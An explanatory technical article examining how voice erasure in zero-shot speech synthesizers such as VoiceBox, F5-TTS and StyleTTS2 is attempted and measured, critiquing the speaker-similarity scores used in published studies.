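# Measuring whether a specific voice has been erased from a speech synthesizer

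## How a synthesizer copies a voice and how erasure is attempted

A zero-shot synthesizer is a text-to-speech model that can speak any text in the voice from a short recording, called the reference clip, even if that voice was absent from its training data. Three seconds of speech can be enough. People use these models for accessibility tools and to produce spoken content, but also to impersonate others. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire voters to skip the Democratic primary.

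Voice erasure is meant to stop a synthesizer from producing one person's voice while leaving it able to copy everyone else's. The person whose voice is to be erased is called the target speaker (papers usually write "forget speaker" or "opt-out speaker"), and everyone else is a retained speaker. Erasure differs from watermarking, which lets someone trace synthetic speech after the fact, and from voice anonymization, which disguises the speaker in an existing recording. All published attempts at erasure act on some stage of the process that leads from clip to speech.

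### From reference clip to output

F5-TTS is a synthesizer with openly released weights, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network does. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe its three inputs in *F5-TTS*: the reference clip, a transcript of the clip, and the new text to be spoken. Software first turns the clip into a mel spectrogram, a grid whose columns are short slices of time, whose rows are bands of frequency, and whose cells record the loudness of each band in each slice. F5-TTS uses 100 bands and about 94 columns per second, so a three-second clip fills about 280 columns.

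The software then sets the length of the new speech. F5-TTS does this by comparing character counts. If a three-second clip has a 45-character transcript and the new text has 90 characters, the new speech is given six seconds. The program adds six empty seconds after the clip, adds the new text after the transcript, and has the network fill the gap.

The developers trained the network by hiding between 70 and 100 percent of each recording's spectrogram and having it restore the hidden part from whatever remained and the full transcript. Both parts came from the same recording, so the network made smaller errors when it carried the audible voice over into the hidden part. The method comes from Voicebox, an earlier synthesizer from Meta. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) stress in *Voicebox* that it needs no labels for speaker, emotion or background noise. The network infers these from the surrounding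 audio.

The gap starts out as random noise, and the network turns the noise into speech by degrees. In training, the developers take a real spectrogram x₁ and a grid of random numbers x₀ of the same size, and mix them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

The network receives the mixture, the value of t, the visible audio and the text. It is trained to output x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the speech, by reducing the squared error of that output. When a user makes a request, there is no x₁, so the program starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly gets a direction from the network and moves a short way along it until t reaches 1. By default, VoiceBox takes 16 steps and runs the network twice in each. According to Chen and colleagues, the early steps form the contours of speech and the later ones add fine detail.

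A setting called guidance strength controls how hard the clip and the text pull on the result. At every step the program computes one direction with the clip and text supplied and another with both withheld, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided direction = with + α·(with − without)

Guidance is off when α = 0. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the first published work on voice erasure in zero-shot synthesizers, sets α to 0.7. The network can compute a direction without the clip and the text because its developers withheld both from some of the training examples, one in five for VoiceBox.

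Once t reaches 1, the program removes the part of the spectrogram that belongs to the clip, and a separate network called a vocoder converts the rest into a sound wave. The same clip and text produce different audio when the noise is drawn again. A synthesizer can therefore produce many outputs for a given person, depending on the clip, the text, the noise and the guidance strength, and any test of erasure samples only some of them.

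StyleTTS2 is the third synthesizer on which researchers have tried erasure. Its style encoder condenses a recording into a short vector that describes how the speaker sounds. A diffusion module generates the same kind of vector from noise, and a decoder then converts the text to speech in the manner the vector specifies. In VoiceBox and F5-TTS, the network has access to the clip's whole spectrogram throughout. Because the voice in StyleTTS2 must instead pass through the short vector, that vector is an obvious place to intervene when removing a voice.

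### Why the person need not be in the training data

These steps take the voice from the clip rather than looking up a stored one. The network learned to continue speech in whatever voice a clip contains by training on recordings of thousands of other people. Kim and colleagues trained their own copy of VoiceBox on LibriHeavy, which contains about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 speakers. They then tested how well it copied voices on LibriSpeech test-clean, a standard test set that shares no speakers with LibriHeavy.

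Voice erasure differs from most machine unlearning, the field that tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, because retraining from scratch without the data is not enough. That is the usual gold standard, and it may suffice for a classifier of medical records. But a zero-shot synthesizer retrained without a person's recordings can still copy their voice as it would any stranger's, because it is designed to copy voices it wasn't trained on. Kim and colleagues include retraining among their comparison methods, along with three others from the unlearning literature: further training on retained speakers only, training to increase the error on the target's recordings (negative gradient), and training that pushes the outputs for the target's clips away from the original model's while keeping other outputs close to the original's (selective KL divergence).

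Lertpetchpun and colleagues argue that a synthesizer encodes the voices of its training speakers more directly than other voices, which should make the training speakers' voices harder to erase. They therefore run most of their tests on training speakers.

### Speaker verifiers and speaker embeddings

To test whether a voice has been erased, researchers mostly use a speaker verifier, a model that judges whether two recordings come from the same person. The verifier converts each recording, whatever its length and wording, into a vector of fixed length called a speaker embedding. Its developers train it to place embeddings of one person's recordings close together and those of different people further apart. To compare two recordings, the verifier computes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings and judges the speaker to be the same if this similarity score is above a threshold.

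The verifier is a separate model from the synthesizer. Some older synthesizers, such as YourTTS, which Le and colleagues use for comparison, take a speaker embedding as their description of the voice. VoiceBox and F5-TTS take the clip itself, and StyleTTS2 computes its own style vector, which no one trained to tell people apart. The verifier's embedding is thus an outside measurement of the synthesizer's output, made by one particular model. The three main erasure studies each use a different verifier. Kim and colleagues use WavLM-TDCNN, Lertpetchpun and colleagues use another model from the WavLM family, and Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, use ECAPA-TDNN.

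### The erasure methods

Kim and colleagues want a synthesizer that responds to the target's clip with intelligible speech in some other voice. That voice should vary, because a fixed substitute might make it possible to recover the original. Training the network to do this directly would require pairing the target's clip with a recording of someone else speaking the same words with exactly the same timing. Such pairs do not exist, so Kim and colleagues propose two workarounds.

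**Sample-guided unlearning** splices real recordings together. The training program takes an utterance by the target, appends one by a randomly chosen retained speaker, joins the two transcripts, hides the whole second utterance and trains the network to restore it. The network thus learns to continue from the target's voice into somebody else's. The drawback, the authors explain, is that the network receives audio only before the gap, whereas VoiceBox normally receives it on both sides. The gap must cover the whole second utterance because a gap in the middle of the splice would teach the network to imitate the abrupt change in tempo and rhythm between two people.

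**Teacher-guided unlearning** generates the missing recordings with a frozen copy of the original synthesizer, called the teacher. The teacher receives text but no voice clip, so it speaks in a voice that depends on the starting noise and changes with each draw. The student, the copy being trained, receives the same text with a clip of the target's voice and is trained to reproduce the teacher's recording. The student also goes through ordinary training on clips from retained speakers, to preserve its general ability to copy voices. The target's clips make up about a fifth of the examples, but their error has a weight of 0.8 in the combined error, against 0.2 for the retained speakers' error. In the main experiment, the targets were ten people, each with about 15 minutes of speech for training, and the student trained for 145,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model.

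**TruS**, the method of Lee and colleagues, leaves the weights of F5-TTS alone and intervenes while speech is being generated. It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the network. Beforehand, the operator runs clips from 30 retained speakers through the synthesizer and averages their activations at every layer and every step, which gives a sort of average speaker. When a request arrives with the target's clip, the program subtracts this average from the activations the clip produces and scales the difference to length one. The result is a direction S, which the authors take to represent what is distinctive about the target. The program then changes the activations X as follows:

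X′ = X − 1.2·(X·S)·S

The product X·S measures how far the activations extend along S. Subtracting that component with a factor of 1 would remove it completely, while a factor of 1.2 leaves a fifth of it pointing the other way. TruS applies this subtraction only in layers where the target's resemblance to the average speaker is below a threshold, and within those layers only at steps where the resemblance is below the layer's mean. The threshold is one standard deviation above the mean over all layers, so it exempts only layers where the resemblance is unusually high. TruS needs only one utterance from the target.

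**Encoder-guided poisoning**, from Lertpetchpun and colleagues, retrains only the diffusion module of StyleTTS2. For each training example, the program picks an utterance by a retained speaker and uses the style encoder to compute the style vector that the diffusion module should produce. Half the time, the program replaces the retained speaker's clip with one from a target speaker but keeps the same style vector as the goal, so the module learns to produce a retained speaker's style when given the target's clip. The substitute voice is thus modelled on real people, whereas the teacher in Kim and colleagues' method makes voices up from noise. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also adapt the teacher-guided idea to StyleTTS2 and call it teacher-guided poisoning. The frozen original module supplies the goal in this version, but it works from a retained speaker's clip, so the procedure is rather different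 from Kim and colleagues'.

Both poisoning methods come with or without a **triplet loss**, an extra penalty that applies only when the clip belongs to a target speaker. Write z for the vector the module produces, r for the retained speaker's vector and f for a vector from one of the target speakers. The penalty is

max(0, ‖z − r‖² − ‖z − f‖² + 0.3)

and it vanishes once the squared distance from z to the target's vector exceeds the squared distance to the retained speaker's vector by at least 0.3. Without it, training only draws the output towards a retained voice. With it, training also drives the output away from the target's.

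The baseline in the same paper is a plain **filter** in front of an unmodified StyleTTS2. A speaker verifier compares each incoming clip with stored recordings of the target speakers, and if any similarity score exceeds 0.86, the filter substitutes a retained speaker's clip. A second version skips the verifier and uses the experimenters' knowledge of who is speaking. No operator could deploy that version, but it shows what filtering would achieve if recognition never failed.

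| Method | Synthesizer | Changes the weights | Operator must recognize the target's clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-guided unlearning | VoiceBox | yes | no |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | VoiceBox | yes | no |
| TruS | F5-TTS | no | yes |
| Encoder-guided poisoning, with or without triplet loss | StyleTTS2 | yes | no |
| Filter | StyleTTS2 | no | yes |

TruS belongs with the filter in the last column because it steers only requests that involve an opted-out speaker. The operator keeps a pool of those speakers' embeddings for this purpose. Lee and colleagues assign retained speakers the scores of the untouched F5-TTS, which assumes that the system never mistakes a retained speaker for a target. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also object that methods of this type protect only a service whose operator controls access. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them without the filter or the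 steering.

A change to the weights is kept when the model file is copied, but it takes more computation. Lee and colleagues, who rebuilt both of Kim and colleagues' methods on F5-TTS, report training times on two graphics processors of 48 hours for the sample-guided version and 430 hours for the teacher-guided one, and they object that every new request requires training again. Their claim that these methods cannot handle people outside the original training data seems too strong, because Kim and colleagues apply both methods to a speaker who was not in their VoiceBox's training data. Neither procedure requires the speaker to have been in that data, but both require recordings of the speaker to train on.

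Recognition is still part of the problem even where the last column has a "no". A retrained synthesizer must still treat the target's clip differently from a clip of someone who sounds much the same, but the boundary between them is now somewhere in the weights, where the operator cannot inspect or adjust it like a threshold of 0.86. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could prevent others with similar voices from using the synthesizer.

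## What it means for a voice to be erased

A developer who says a synthesizer no longer speaks in someone's voice may be making any of four claims. Each claim needs different evidence and a different comparison.

| Claim | What it asserts | What to compare the changed synthesizer with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data removal | The synthesizer is as it would be if its developers had never trained it on the target's recordings | A synthesizer retrained without those recordings |
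| 2. Ordinary suppression | Given an ordinary clip of the target, the synthesizer does not copy the target's voice | Unrelated speakers, who show how much two different people resemble each other anyway |
| 3. Full suppression | No clip, text or setting makes the synthesizer produce the target's voice | The closest match among an equally large number of unrelated voices |
| 4. Durability | Nobody can cheaply restore the ability to copy the target | The original synthesizer, for how much of its ability returns and at what cost |

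Full suppression implies ordinary suppression, because an ordinary clip is one of the possible inputs. Durability presupposes ordinary suppression, because an ability has to be suppressed before anyone can restore it. Durability also implies a limited form of full suppression, because if an attacker can find a clip that works in an afternoon, the ability was easy to recover even though no weight changed. Data removal neither implies nor is implied by any of the other claims.

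The erasure studies tend to describe their goal as full suppression but test ordinary suppression. Kim and colleagues want to ensure that an opted-out voice "cannot be regenerated under any circumstances", but their formal objective requires only that the synthesizer produce some other voice when given the target's own clip. Lee and colleagues also want to prohibit the voice altogether, but they report average scores on ordinary clips. Lertpetchpun and colleagues call their task "capability erasure" to distinguish it from data removal. Kim and colleagues cite the right to be forgotten in European data protection law as a motive, but that right concerns personal data and so seems closer to data removal.

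### Removing the recordings leaves the ability

The clearest evidence that data removal is not enough is Kim and colleagues' retraining baseline, which they call exact unlearning. They retrained VoiceBox from scratch with the same configuration but without the ten target speakers, then gave it three-second clips of those speakers and measured how closely the output resembled each clip. The average similarity score was 0.687, compared with 0.708 for the original synthesizer. On the same verifier, pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 when both were of the same person and 0.09 when they were of different people. The retrained synthesizer's imitations were thus about as close to the clip as another genuine recording of the speaker would be.

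This synthesizer satisfies data removal by construction, so the result doesn't depend on how well an approximate removal method worked. The recordings may have contributed even less than the small fall of 0.021. The same retraining lowered the score for people who were in neither version's training data from 0.649 to 0.643, which suggests that the new model was slightly worse at copying voices in general.

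Fine-tuning only on retained speakers also made little difference. After 145,000 more steps, VoiceBox scored 0.675 on the targets, lower than the model that had never encountered them. That is odd if the scores measure forgetting, but differences this small may just reflect variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues ran the same baseline on F5-TTS and found an even smaller effect. After 52 hours of fine-tuning on two graphics processors, similarity to ten speakers from its training data fell from 0.657 to 0.656.

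The opposite case is a speaker who was never in the training data, so the original synthesizer already satisfies data removal. Kim and colleagues took such a speaker from LibriTTS, another collection of audiobook recordings, and VoiceBox copied the voice with a similarity score of 0.678. Teacher-guided unlearning reduced this to 0.186 and sample-guided unlearning to 0.157. The speech remained intelligible, with the word error rate (the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong) rising from 5.1 percent to 5.3 and 5.5 percent respectively.

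To get this result, the researchers had to train VoiceBox on the speaker's recordings for the first time. Before the procedure, the synthesizer satisfied data removal but not ordinary suppression, and afterwards the reverse was true. The experiment seems to have involved only one speaker, which is enough to show that either claim can hold without the other, but is little evidence of how reliably the methods work on strangers. Lee and colleagues tested TruS on ten speakers absent from the training data of F5-TTS, and the score fell much less, from 0.668 to 0.488, although they used a different verifier, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

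Data removal can still matter to someone who never consented to the use of their recordings. In speech recognition, it may be all that the person wants. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) notes that earlier unlearning methods made recognizers worse at transcribing the targeted speakers, which conflicts with the goal of a recognizer that works for everyone. It distinguishes those methods from removing a speaker's traces while preserving the recognizer's ability to transcribe that speaker. A voice actor might similarly withdraw recordings from a synthesizer's training data but still want to use the synthesizer with their own clip. Similarity scores can't establish whether such a withdrawal succeeded. Membership inference addresses that question with statistical tests for whether given data were used in training.

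The claims can also conflict in practice. Kim, Kang and colleagues point out in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (2026) that a provider who wants to continue suppressing earlier targets while adding new ones may have to keep the recordings of everyone who asked for deletion. TruS and the filter have a milder version of this problem because their operators must keep something to recognize each target by.

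### Other inputs and later changes

A low average on ordinary clips leaves most possible inputs untested. Kim and colleagues report a score of 0.169 for their ten targets after teacher-guided unlearning, measured on clean audiobook clips at one guidance strength. When they turned guidance off, the same synthesizer scored 0.265. This is still far below the original 0.708, but the degree of suppression depends on a setting the user may control. An attacker could also try noisy clips, edited clips or clips of another person who sounds like the target. A test for full suppression therefore needs to search deliberately for the worst case.

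Even full suppression would hold only for the weights as they are. Kim and colleagues tested durability by training the erased VoiceBox on recordings of all ten targets, as an attacker might:

| Synthesizer | Speech per target | Further training steps | Similarity to targets | Similarity to other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| After teacher-guided unlearning | – | – | 0.169 | 0.631 |
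| Retrained by the attacker | 15 minutes | 36,250 | 0.735 | 0.303 |
| Retrained by the attacker | 1 minute | 14,500 | 0.162 | 0.226 |

The paper concludes that the original model is not recoverable, because the attacker's version, made with 15 minutes of speech per target, could no longer copy other people. But an impersonator needs only the target's voice, and that came back more strongly than before. The paper argues that anyone with that much speech could get a similar result by training an ordinary synthesizer. That is fair, but the same argument applies to someone with only three seconds of speech, who could use the openly released F5-TTS instead. Erasing a voice from one synthesizer therefore protects the target only to the extent that the alternatives are worse or harder to get.

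The failed attempt with one minute of speech is weaker evidence of durability than it looks, because an erased voice can return without any recordings of the target. Kim, Kang and colleagues applied teacher-guided unlearning to one speaker at a time. The first speaker's similarity score fell from 0.721 to 0.164, but rose to 0.612 after they erased a second speaker without using the first one's data. Training for the second request rewards the synthesizer for copying retained speakers and no longer penalizes it for copying the first target. Because the synthesizer generalizes across voices, this training also restores its ability to copy the first target.

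Each request took 10,000 training steps, far fewer than the erasure in the earlier study's main experiment, and a longer erasure might be harder to undo. Kim, Kang and colleagues propose CORTIS, a method to prevent the revival. It confines each update to the 30 percent of weights most relevant to the current target and removes any part that lies along directions used for earlier targets. After three requests, the three targets had similarity scores between 0.124 and 0.172, while similarity for other speakers fell from 0.649 to 0.557. Kim, Kang and colleagues showed durability against the provider's own later updates but did not test deliberate attempts at recovery. *ROVER*, a paper on erasing identities from image generators, likewise treats resistance to relearning attacks as a separate problem from interference between successive erasures.

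### What the synthesizer should produce instead

Ordinary suppression requires only that the synthesizer not produce the target's voice, and doesn't specify what the user should hear instead. Noise would meet that requirement, and one of the baselines in Kim and colleagues did produce noise for the targets' clips, which they count as a failure. Lertpetchpun and colleagues substitute a retained speaker's voice, but this makes a real person who has no part in the request appear to say the user's words. A made-up voice avoids that problem.

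A synthesizer could also refuse a request for an erased voice by returning silence or a spoken notice, though none of the three main erasure studies tries this. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, 2026) tests refusal in models that answer questions about speech. One group of its methods trains the model to refuse safely when asked for private information, and the methods in the study reduce leakage of such information by up to 80 percent. A refusal would confirm to anyone with a clip that its speaker had opted out, but a random voice reveals much the same thing, since the user can hear that it doesn't match. If the system mistakes someone else for the erased speaker, that person can at least learn from the refusal what went wrong.

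Kim and colleagues argue that a synthesizer should respond to the target with a random voice, because a random voice has no pattern to exploit. If the synthesizer always responded in the same way, they reason, an attacker could recognize the pattern and use it to work back to the target's voice. For example, if the synthesizer learned to shift the target's pitch, a malicious user could shift it back and have the target's voice speaking new words.

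The pitch example is convincing only because the output still depends on the target's voice. If a voice is represented by a number v, a pitch shift produces v + c, and anyone who learns c can subtract it to recover v. A single stock voice k, used for every target, is perfectly consistent but contains no information about v. If each target had their own stock voice, listeners might learn which target each one stood for, but they still couldn't work out what that person sounds like, as long as the operator had assigned the voices without regard to how the targets sound. The second premise therefore holds for disguises of the target's voice but not for replacements unrelated to it.

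Randomness does not guarantee safety either. Suppose the synthesizer adds a different random shift each time, and the shifts average out to zero. An attacker could then average many outputs and get close to v, even though no two outputs are alike. The argument holds only if the output is independent of the target, meaning that the range of output voices is the same whichever target's clip the user supplies. Teacher-guided unlearning aims for this independence because the teacher never receives the target's clip, so the training goal is better than the argument given for it. The trained synthesizer may still not achieve independence, and variety in its output would not prove that it had.

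### Twins and impersonators

Suppose a clip of the target's twin is indistinguishable from a clip of the target. The synthesizer receives only audio, so it must treat both clips the same way. If it copies the twin's voice, it also produces the target's, but if it doesn't, it no longer works for a speaker it was supposed to retain. No erasure method can satisfy both people without information from outside the clip, such as proof of the user's identity, which only a service that controls access could require.

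Kim and colleagues tested a much easier version of this problem. They selected clips of retained speakers whose similarity score with at least one target clip was above 0.40, and compared how well each synthesizer copied them:

| Synthesizer | Similarity to the retained speaker's clip |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.637 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.622 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.411 |
| Negative gradient | 0.393 |
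| Selective KL divergence | 0.316 |

Teacher-guided unlearning thus preserved these voices almost completely. But 0.40 is a low threshold for calling a speaker a sound-alike. Kim, Kang and colleagues, who use the same verifier, found that, excluding outliers, scores for different people reached 0.32 and scores for the same person started at 0.46. Many of the selected speakers may therefore have sounded only somewhat like a target.

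Kim and colleagues also measured the correlation between how closely a retained speaker resembled a target and how well the synthesizer copied that speaker. If the synthesizer were mistaking retained speakers for targets, copying should get worse as the resemblance grew. Instead, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.14. This counts against widespread confusion, but most people in a general test set sound nothing like any target, so the correlation could easily miss a failure that affects only the closest few.

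Success on this test also makes full suppression harder, because the better a synthesizer copies people who sound like the target, the more useful their clips are to someone who wants the target's voice. A professional impersonator, for example, can record a clip in the target's manner and ask for a copy. This request is legitimate if erasure protects a person, since the clip belongs to somebody else, but the synthesizer should block it if erasure protects a voice. Protecting the voice fits the harm better, because a listener deceived by the output won't care whose clip it came from. However, it also restricts people who naturally sound like the target and have done nothing to imitate them.

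### Accent and rhythm without the timbre

A synthesizer might change the target's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people saying the same words at the same pitch and pace, but keep the accent and rhythm. Lee and colleagues intend TruS to do something like this, removing identity while preserving emotion and prosody, the melody and timing of speech. They tested it on ten speakers from CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech by actors. Emotional similarity to the reference clip, measured with a separate model, was 0.732 for the unmodified F5-TTS and 0.723 with TruS, while speaker similarity fell from 0.217 to 0.131. But the starting speaker similarity of 0.217 is very low. F5-TTS had hardly copied these voices, so we can't tell from this test whether TruS can separate a well-copied voice from its prosody.

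In their listening test, Kim and colleagues asked participants to consider speaking style as well as the speaker when judging similarity. Their unlearning methods may still leave some of the target's rhythm unchanged. VoiceBox uses a separate network to predict how long each sound should last, and the unlearning objective trains only the network that fills in the spectrogram. If the timing network uses the clip, some of the target's pace could carry over into the new voice.

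To judge whether a remaining accent identifies the target, evaluators should compare the output with unrelated speakers who have the same accent. If the output resembles the target no more than another person from the same town does, the synthesizer has kept something that thousands of people share. A distinctive cadence is different, because listeners may recognize a well-known speaker by it even when the timbre is wrong. An erasure claim should therefore state whether it covers manner of speaking or timbre alone. A low score from a speaker verifier does not show which was erased, because developers train verifiers to tell people apart using any features that help.

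### Chance resemblance

Teacher-guided unlearning does not prevent a random voice from happening to sound like the target, because the teacher can generate any voice, including one close to the target's. Ordinary suppression allows such chance matches if they are no more common than among unrelated speakers, but full suppression, taken literally, allows none. With enough attempts, any synthesizer that can produce a wide range of voices will come close to any given voice, so even one with no information about the target would fail this literal standard. A more reasonable standard requires that, however many inputs are tried, none comes closer to the target than the best match among the same number of unrelated voices.

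Lertpetchpun and colleagues' results show why this comparison is necessary. They were concerned that suppressing one of their 15 targets might produce another target's voice, so they compared each output with the 14 targets whose clips they had not used to generate it and took the highest score. After encoder-guided poisoning, these maxima averaged 0.91, above their filter's 0.86 threshold for treating two voices as the same, which they interpret as leakage. But the unmodified StyleTTS2 also scored 0.91, even though it was copying the person in the clip. Its output scored only 0.88 against that person's own clip, although the two numbers are not quite comparable because the maximum uses an average embedding for each target. Almost any voice may therefore get a high maximum from this verifier when compared with 14 people. Scoring the copies of retained speakers against the same targets would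 show how much of the 0.91 is chance, but they do not report this.

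## Similarity scores between speaker embeddings

Most of the published evidence for erasure consists of similarity scores. If a and b are the speaker embeddings of two recordings, each a list of n numbers, the score is

s(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

where ‖a‖, the length of a, is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only the directions of the embeddings matter. The score is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

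### From clips to an average

Kim and colleagues set aside about five minutes of each target's speech for testing. For every test utterance, they

1. pick another recording by the same speaker at random and crop three seconds from it, which become the reference clip;
2. have the synthesizer speak the text of the test utterance in the voice of the clip;
3. run the verifier on the clip and on the output to get two embeddings;
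4. compute the cosine between the two.

The published similarity score is the mean over all test utterances of all targets. The score for retained speakers is computed the same way on LibriSpeech test-clean. Kim, Kang and colleagues generate each output three times from different starting noise, average the three scores, and report each target's score separately.

A separate score for each target is useful because the mean can be low despite a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a synthesizer still copied one of ten targets at the original score of 0.708, while its outputs for the other nine scored 0.09, this verifier's average for two different people. The mean would be 0.152, lower than the 0.169 that Kim and colleagues report for teacher-guided unlearning. Their smaller experiments make such a failure unlikely in their case, since the method left a score of 0.164 with one target and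 0.159 with three.

The same thing could happen within a single target if the synthesizer copied the voice from a few clips and failed to copy it from the rest. Kim, Kang and colleagues report a mean of 0.162 and a standard deviation of 0.074 for the first speaker they erased with CORTIS, their method for successive requests. A mixture of perfect copies and unrelated voices with that mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The smaller reported deviation counts against such a mixture, but their description doesn't make clear whether it measures the spread between outputs or only between random seeds.

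### Resemblance to the clip and resemblance to the person

The score compares the output with the clip that prompted it. VoiceBox and F5-TTS copy the clip's background noise and mood along with the voice, and both noise and mood can affect a speaker embedding. That probably explains why the unmodified VoiceBox scored 0.708 against its clips, higher than the 0.66 average for two genuine recordings of one person. For one of Kim, Kang and colleagues' target speakers, the copies scored 0.866, near the top of the range for genuine pairs.

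The score can therefore mislead in either direction after erasure. If the synthesizer keeps the target's voice but no longer reproduces the sound of the room, the score falls even though the output resembles the person as much as before. If the voice changes but the sound of the room remains, the score stays higher than it would for an unrelated recording. Comparing the output with recordings of the target made on other occasions would reduce both errors.

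A convenient way to do this is to average the embeddings of many recordings and score the output against the average. Lertpetchpun and colleagues use such averages to compare the output with the other targets, but not with the person whose clip produced it. Their results therefore lack the comparison most directly relevant to erasure.

Scores against an average run higher than scores against a single clip. Take n recordings of one person whose embeddings have length 1 and whose scores with each other are all ρ. If an output scores s with every one of them, its score with their average is

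s / √((1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n)

which approaches s/√ρ as n grows. With ρ = 0.66, a further genuine recording of the person would score 0.66 against one clip but 0.81 against the average. Different people would go from 0.09 to 0.11.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues don't report ρ for their verifier. If 0.88, the unmodified StyleTTS2's score against its clips, is a reasonable estimate of ρ, their maximum of 0.91 against average embeddings corresponds to about 0.85 against a single clip. That is slightly below their 0.86 threshold, so the leakage they infer from the maximum looks even less certain.

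### The range of a verifier

On the verifier that Kim and colleagues use, two recordings of the same person score close to 0.63 on average. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also use a verifier from the WavLM family, but on theirs, recordings of two different people score 0.63.

Kim and colleagues' averages for real speech, 0.66 and 0.09, come from 100 random pairs of each kind in LibriSpeech test-clean. The middle half of the same-speaker pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.76, and the middle half of the different-speaker pairs between 0.02 and 0.17. The limits of 0.46 and 0.32 come from a later sample of 200 pairs. Excluding outliers, Kim, Kang and colleagues found same-speaker scores as high as 0.90 and different-speaker scores as low as −0.05 in that sample.

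Lertpetchpun and colleagues give no such figures for real pairs, but one of their baselines provides an equivalent. This baseline is a filter that always recognizes a target and substitutes another person's clip. The resulting output still scored 0.63 on average against the target's clip, both with one target and with 15. For speakers from outside the training data, the average was 0.61 with one target and 0.68 with 15, so the score also depends on who the target is.

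Two verifiers can differ this much and still be equally good at telling people apart. Take a verifier whose embeddings all have length 1, and build another by adding one fixed vector to every embedding. If the fixed vector is at right angles to all the embeddings and has a squared length of c, every score s becomes

s′ = (s + c) / (1 + c)

With c = 1.5, the average score rises from 0.09 to 0.64 for different people and from 0.66 to 0.86 for the same person, and the original VoiceBox's score rises from 0.708 to 0.88. These values almost exactly match those from the StyleTTS2 verifier. The real difference between the two models is surely more complicated, but the example shows that a common component in the embeddings can raise all scores without making any two voices more alike.

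### Rescaling the scores

If d is the average score for different speakers and m the average for the same speaker, the rescaled score is

r = (s − d) / (m − d)

The score r is 0 when the output resembles the clip no more than a stranger's recording does, and 1 when it resembles the clip as much as another genuine recording of the speaker does. In the example with the added vector, c cancels out, so both verifiers give the same r.

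For the original VoiceBox, r = (0.708 − 0.09) / (0.66 − 0.09) = 0.618 / 0.57, or about 1.08. For teacher-guided unlearning it is 0.079 / 0.57, or about 0.14. The other methods that Kim and colleagues tested on ten targets can go on the same scale:

| Synthesizer | Targets, score | Targets, rescaled | Retained speakers, score | Retained speakers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 0.708 | 1.08 | 0.649 | 0.98 |
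| Retrained without the targets | 0.687 | 1.05 | 0.643 | 0.97 |
| Negative gradient | 0.402 | 0.55 | 0.437 | 0.61 |
| Selective KL divergence | 0.179 | 0.16 | 0.408 | 0.56 |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 0.18 | 0.523 | 0.76 |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.14 | 0.631 | 0.95 |

Selective KL divergence seems to do slightly better on the targets than sample-guided unlearning, but this baseline produced noise, with a word error rate of 47 percent for the targets against 2.5 percent for sample-guided unlearning. Noise also scores low because it doesn't resemble the target's voice, so a low score is evidence of a changed voice only if the output is still speech. The negative gradient method lowered scores almost equally for target and retained speakers, so it damaged voice copying in general.

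Teacher-guided unlearning comes closest to the aim, but its score of 0.14 is still above 0. Kim and colleagues argue that 0.169 matches the scores of real pairs from different speakers because it lies within the middle half of them. But 0.169 is an average and lies at the very top of that half, so about three quarters of random pairs of different speakers are less alike than a typical output and its clip. With 100 pairs, the 0.09 is accurate to within about 0.02, so the random choice of pairs does not explain the difference.

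It is harder to tell whether the difference reflects residual imitation. The pairs of strangers were real recordings of LibriSpeech readers, whereas the tests compared synthetic speech with three-second clips from a different collection. A better baseline would be the similarity between the same target clips and speech that the frozen teacher generates from text alone. That speech passes through the same network and vocoder but contains no information about the target. Kim and colleagues generate such speech to compute their randomness measure, spk-ZRF, but don't report how similar it is to the targets.

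Kim, Kang and colleagues use a looser criterion, counting an erasure as failed only if a target's average exceeds 0.32, the upper end of the range for single pairs. A synthesizer with an average of 0.31 would pass, even though r would be 0.39 and nearly all pairs of strangers score below 0.31. Limits for single pairs are suited to decisions about single outputs, but a target's average should be compared with the average for strangers.

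### Teacher-guided and encoder-guided poisoning on StyleTTS2

For StyleTTS2, the score with a replaced clip can serve as d. Lertpetchpun and colleagues give no average for genuine pairs, so the unmodified synthesizer's 0.88 has to serve as m, and a rescaled value of 1 means "as close as before the change". The original scores have only two decimals, so the rescaled values in brackets are uncertain by a few hundredths.

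| Method | 1 target | 15 targets | 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-guided poisoning | 0.77 (0.56) | 0.72 (0.36) | 0.78 (0.58) |
| Teacher-guided, with triplet loss | 0.74 (0.44) | 0.74 (0.44) | 0.77 (0.54) |
| Encoder-guided poisoning | 0.77 (0.56) | 0.74 (0.44) | 0.81 (0.71) |
| Encoder-guided, with triplet loss | 0.48 (−0.60) | 0.71 (0.32) | 0.72 (0.33) |

A fall in similarity from 0.88 to 0.77 covers nearly half the distance to a stranger's voice, although it is only one eighth of the original score. With 100 targets, similarity after teacher-guided poisoning was 0.78 for the targets and 0.79 for retained speakers, whose original score was 0.87. The training had made StyleTTS2 worse at copying everyone, with little difference between targets and retained speakers.

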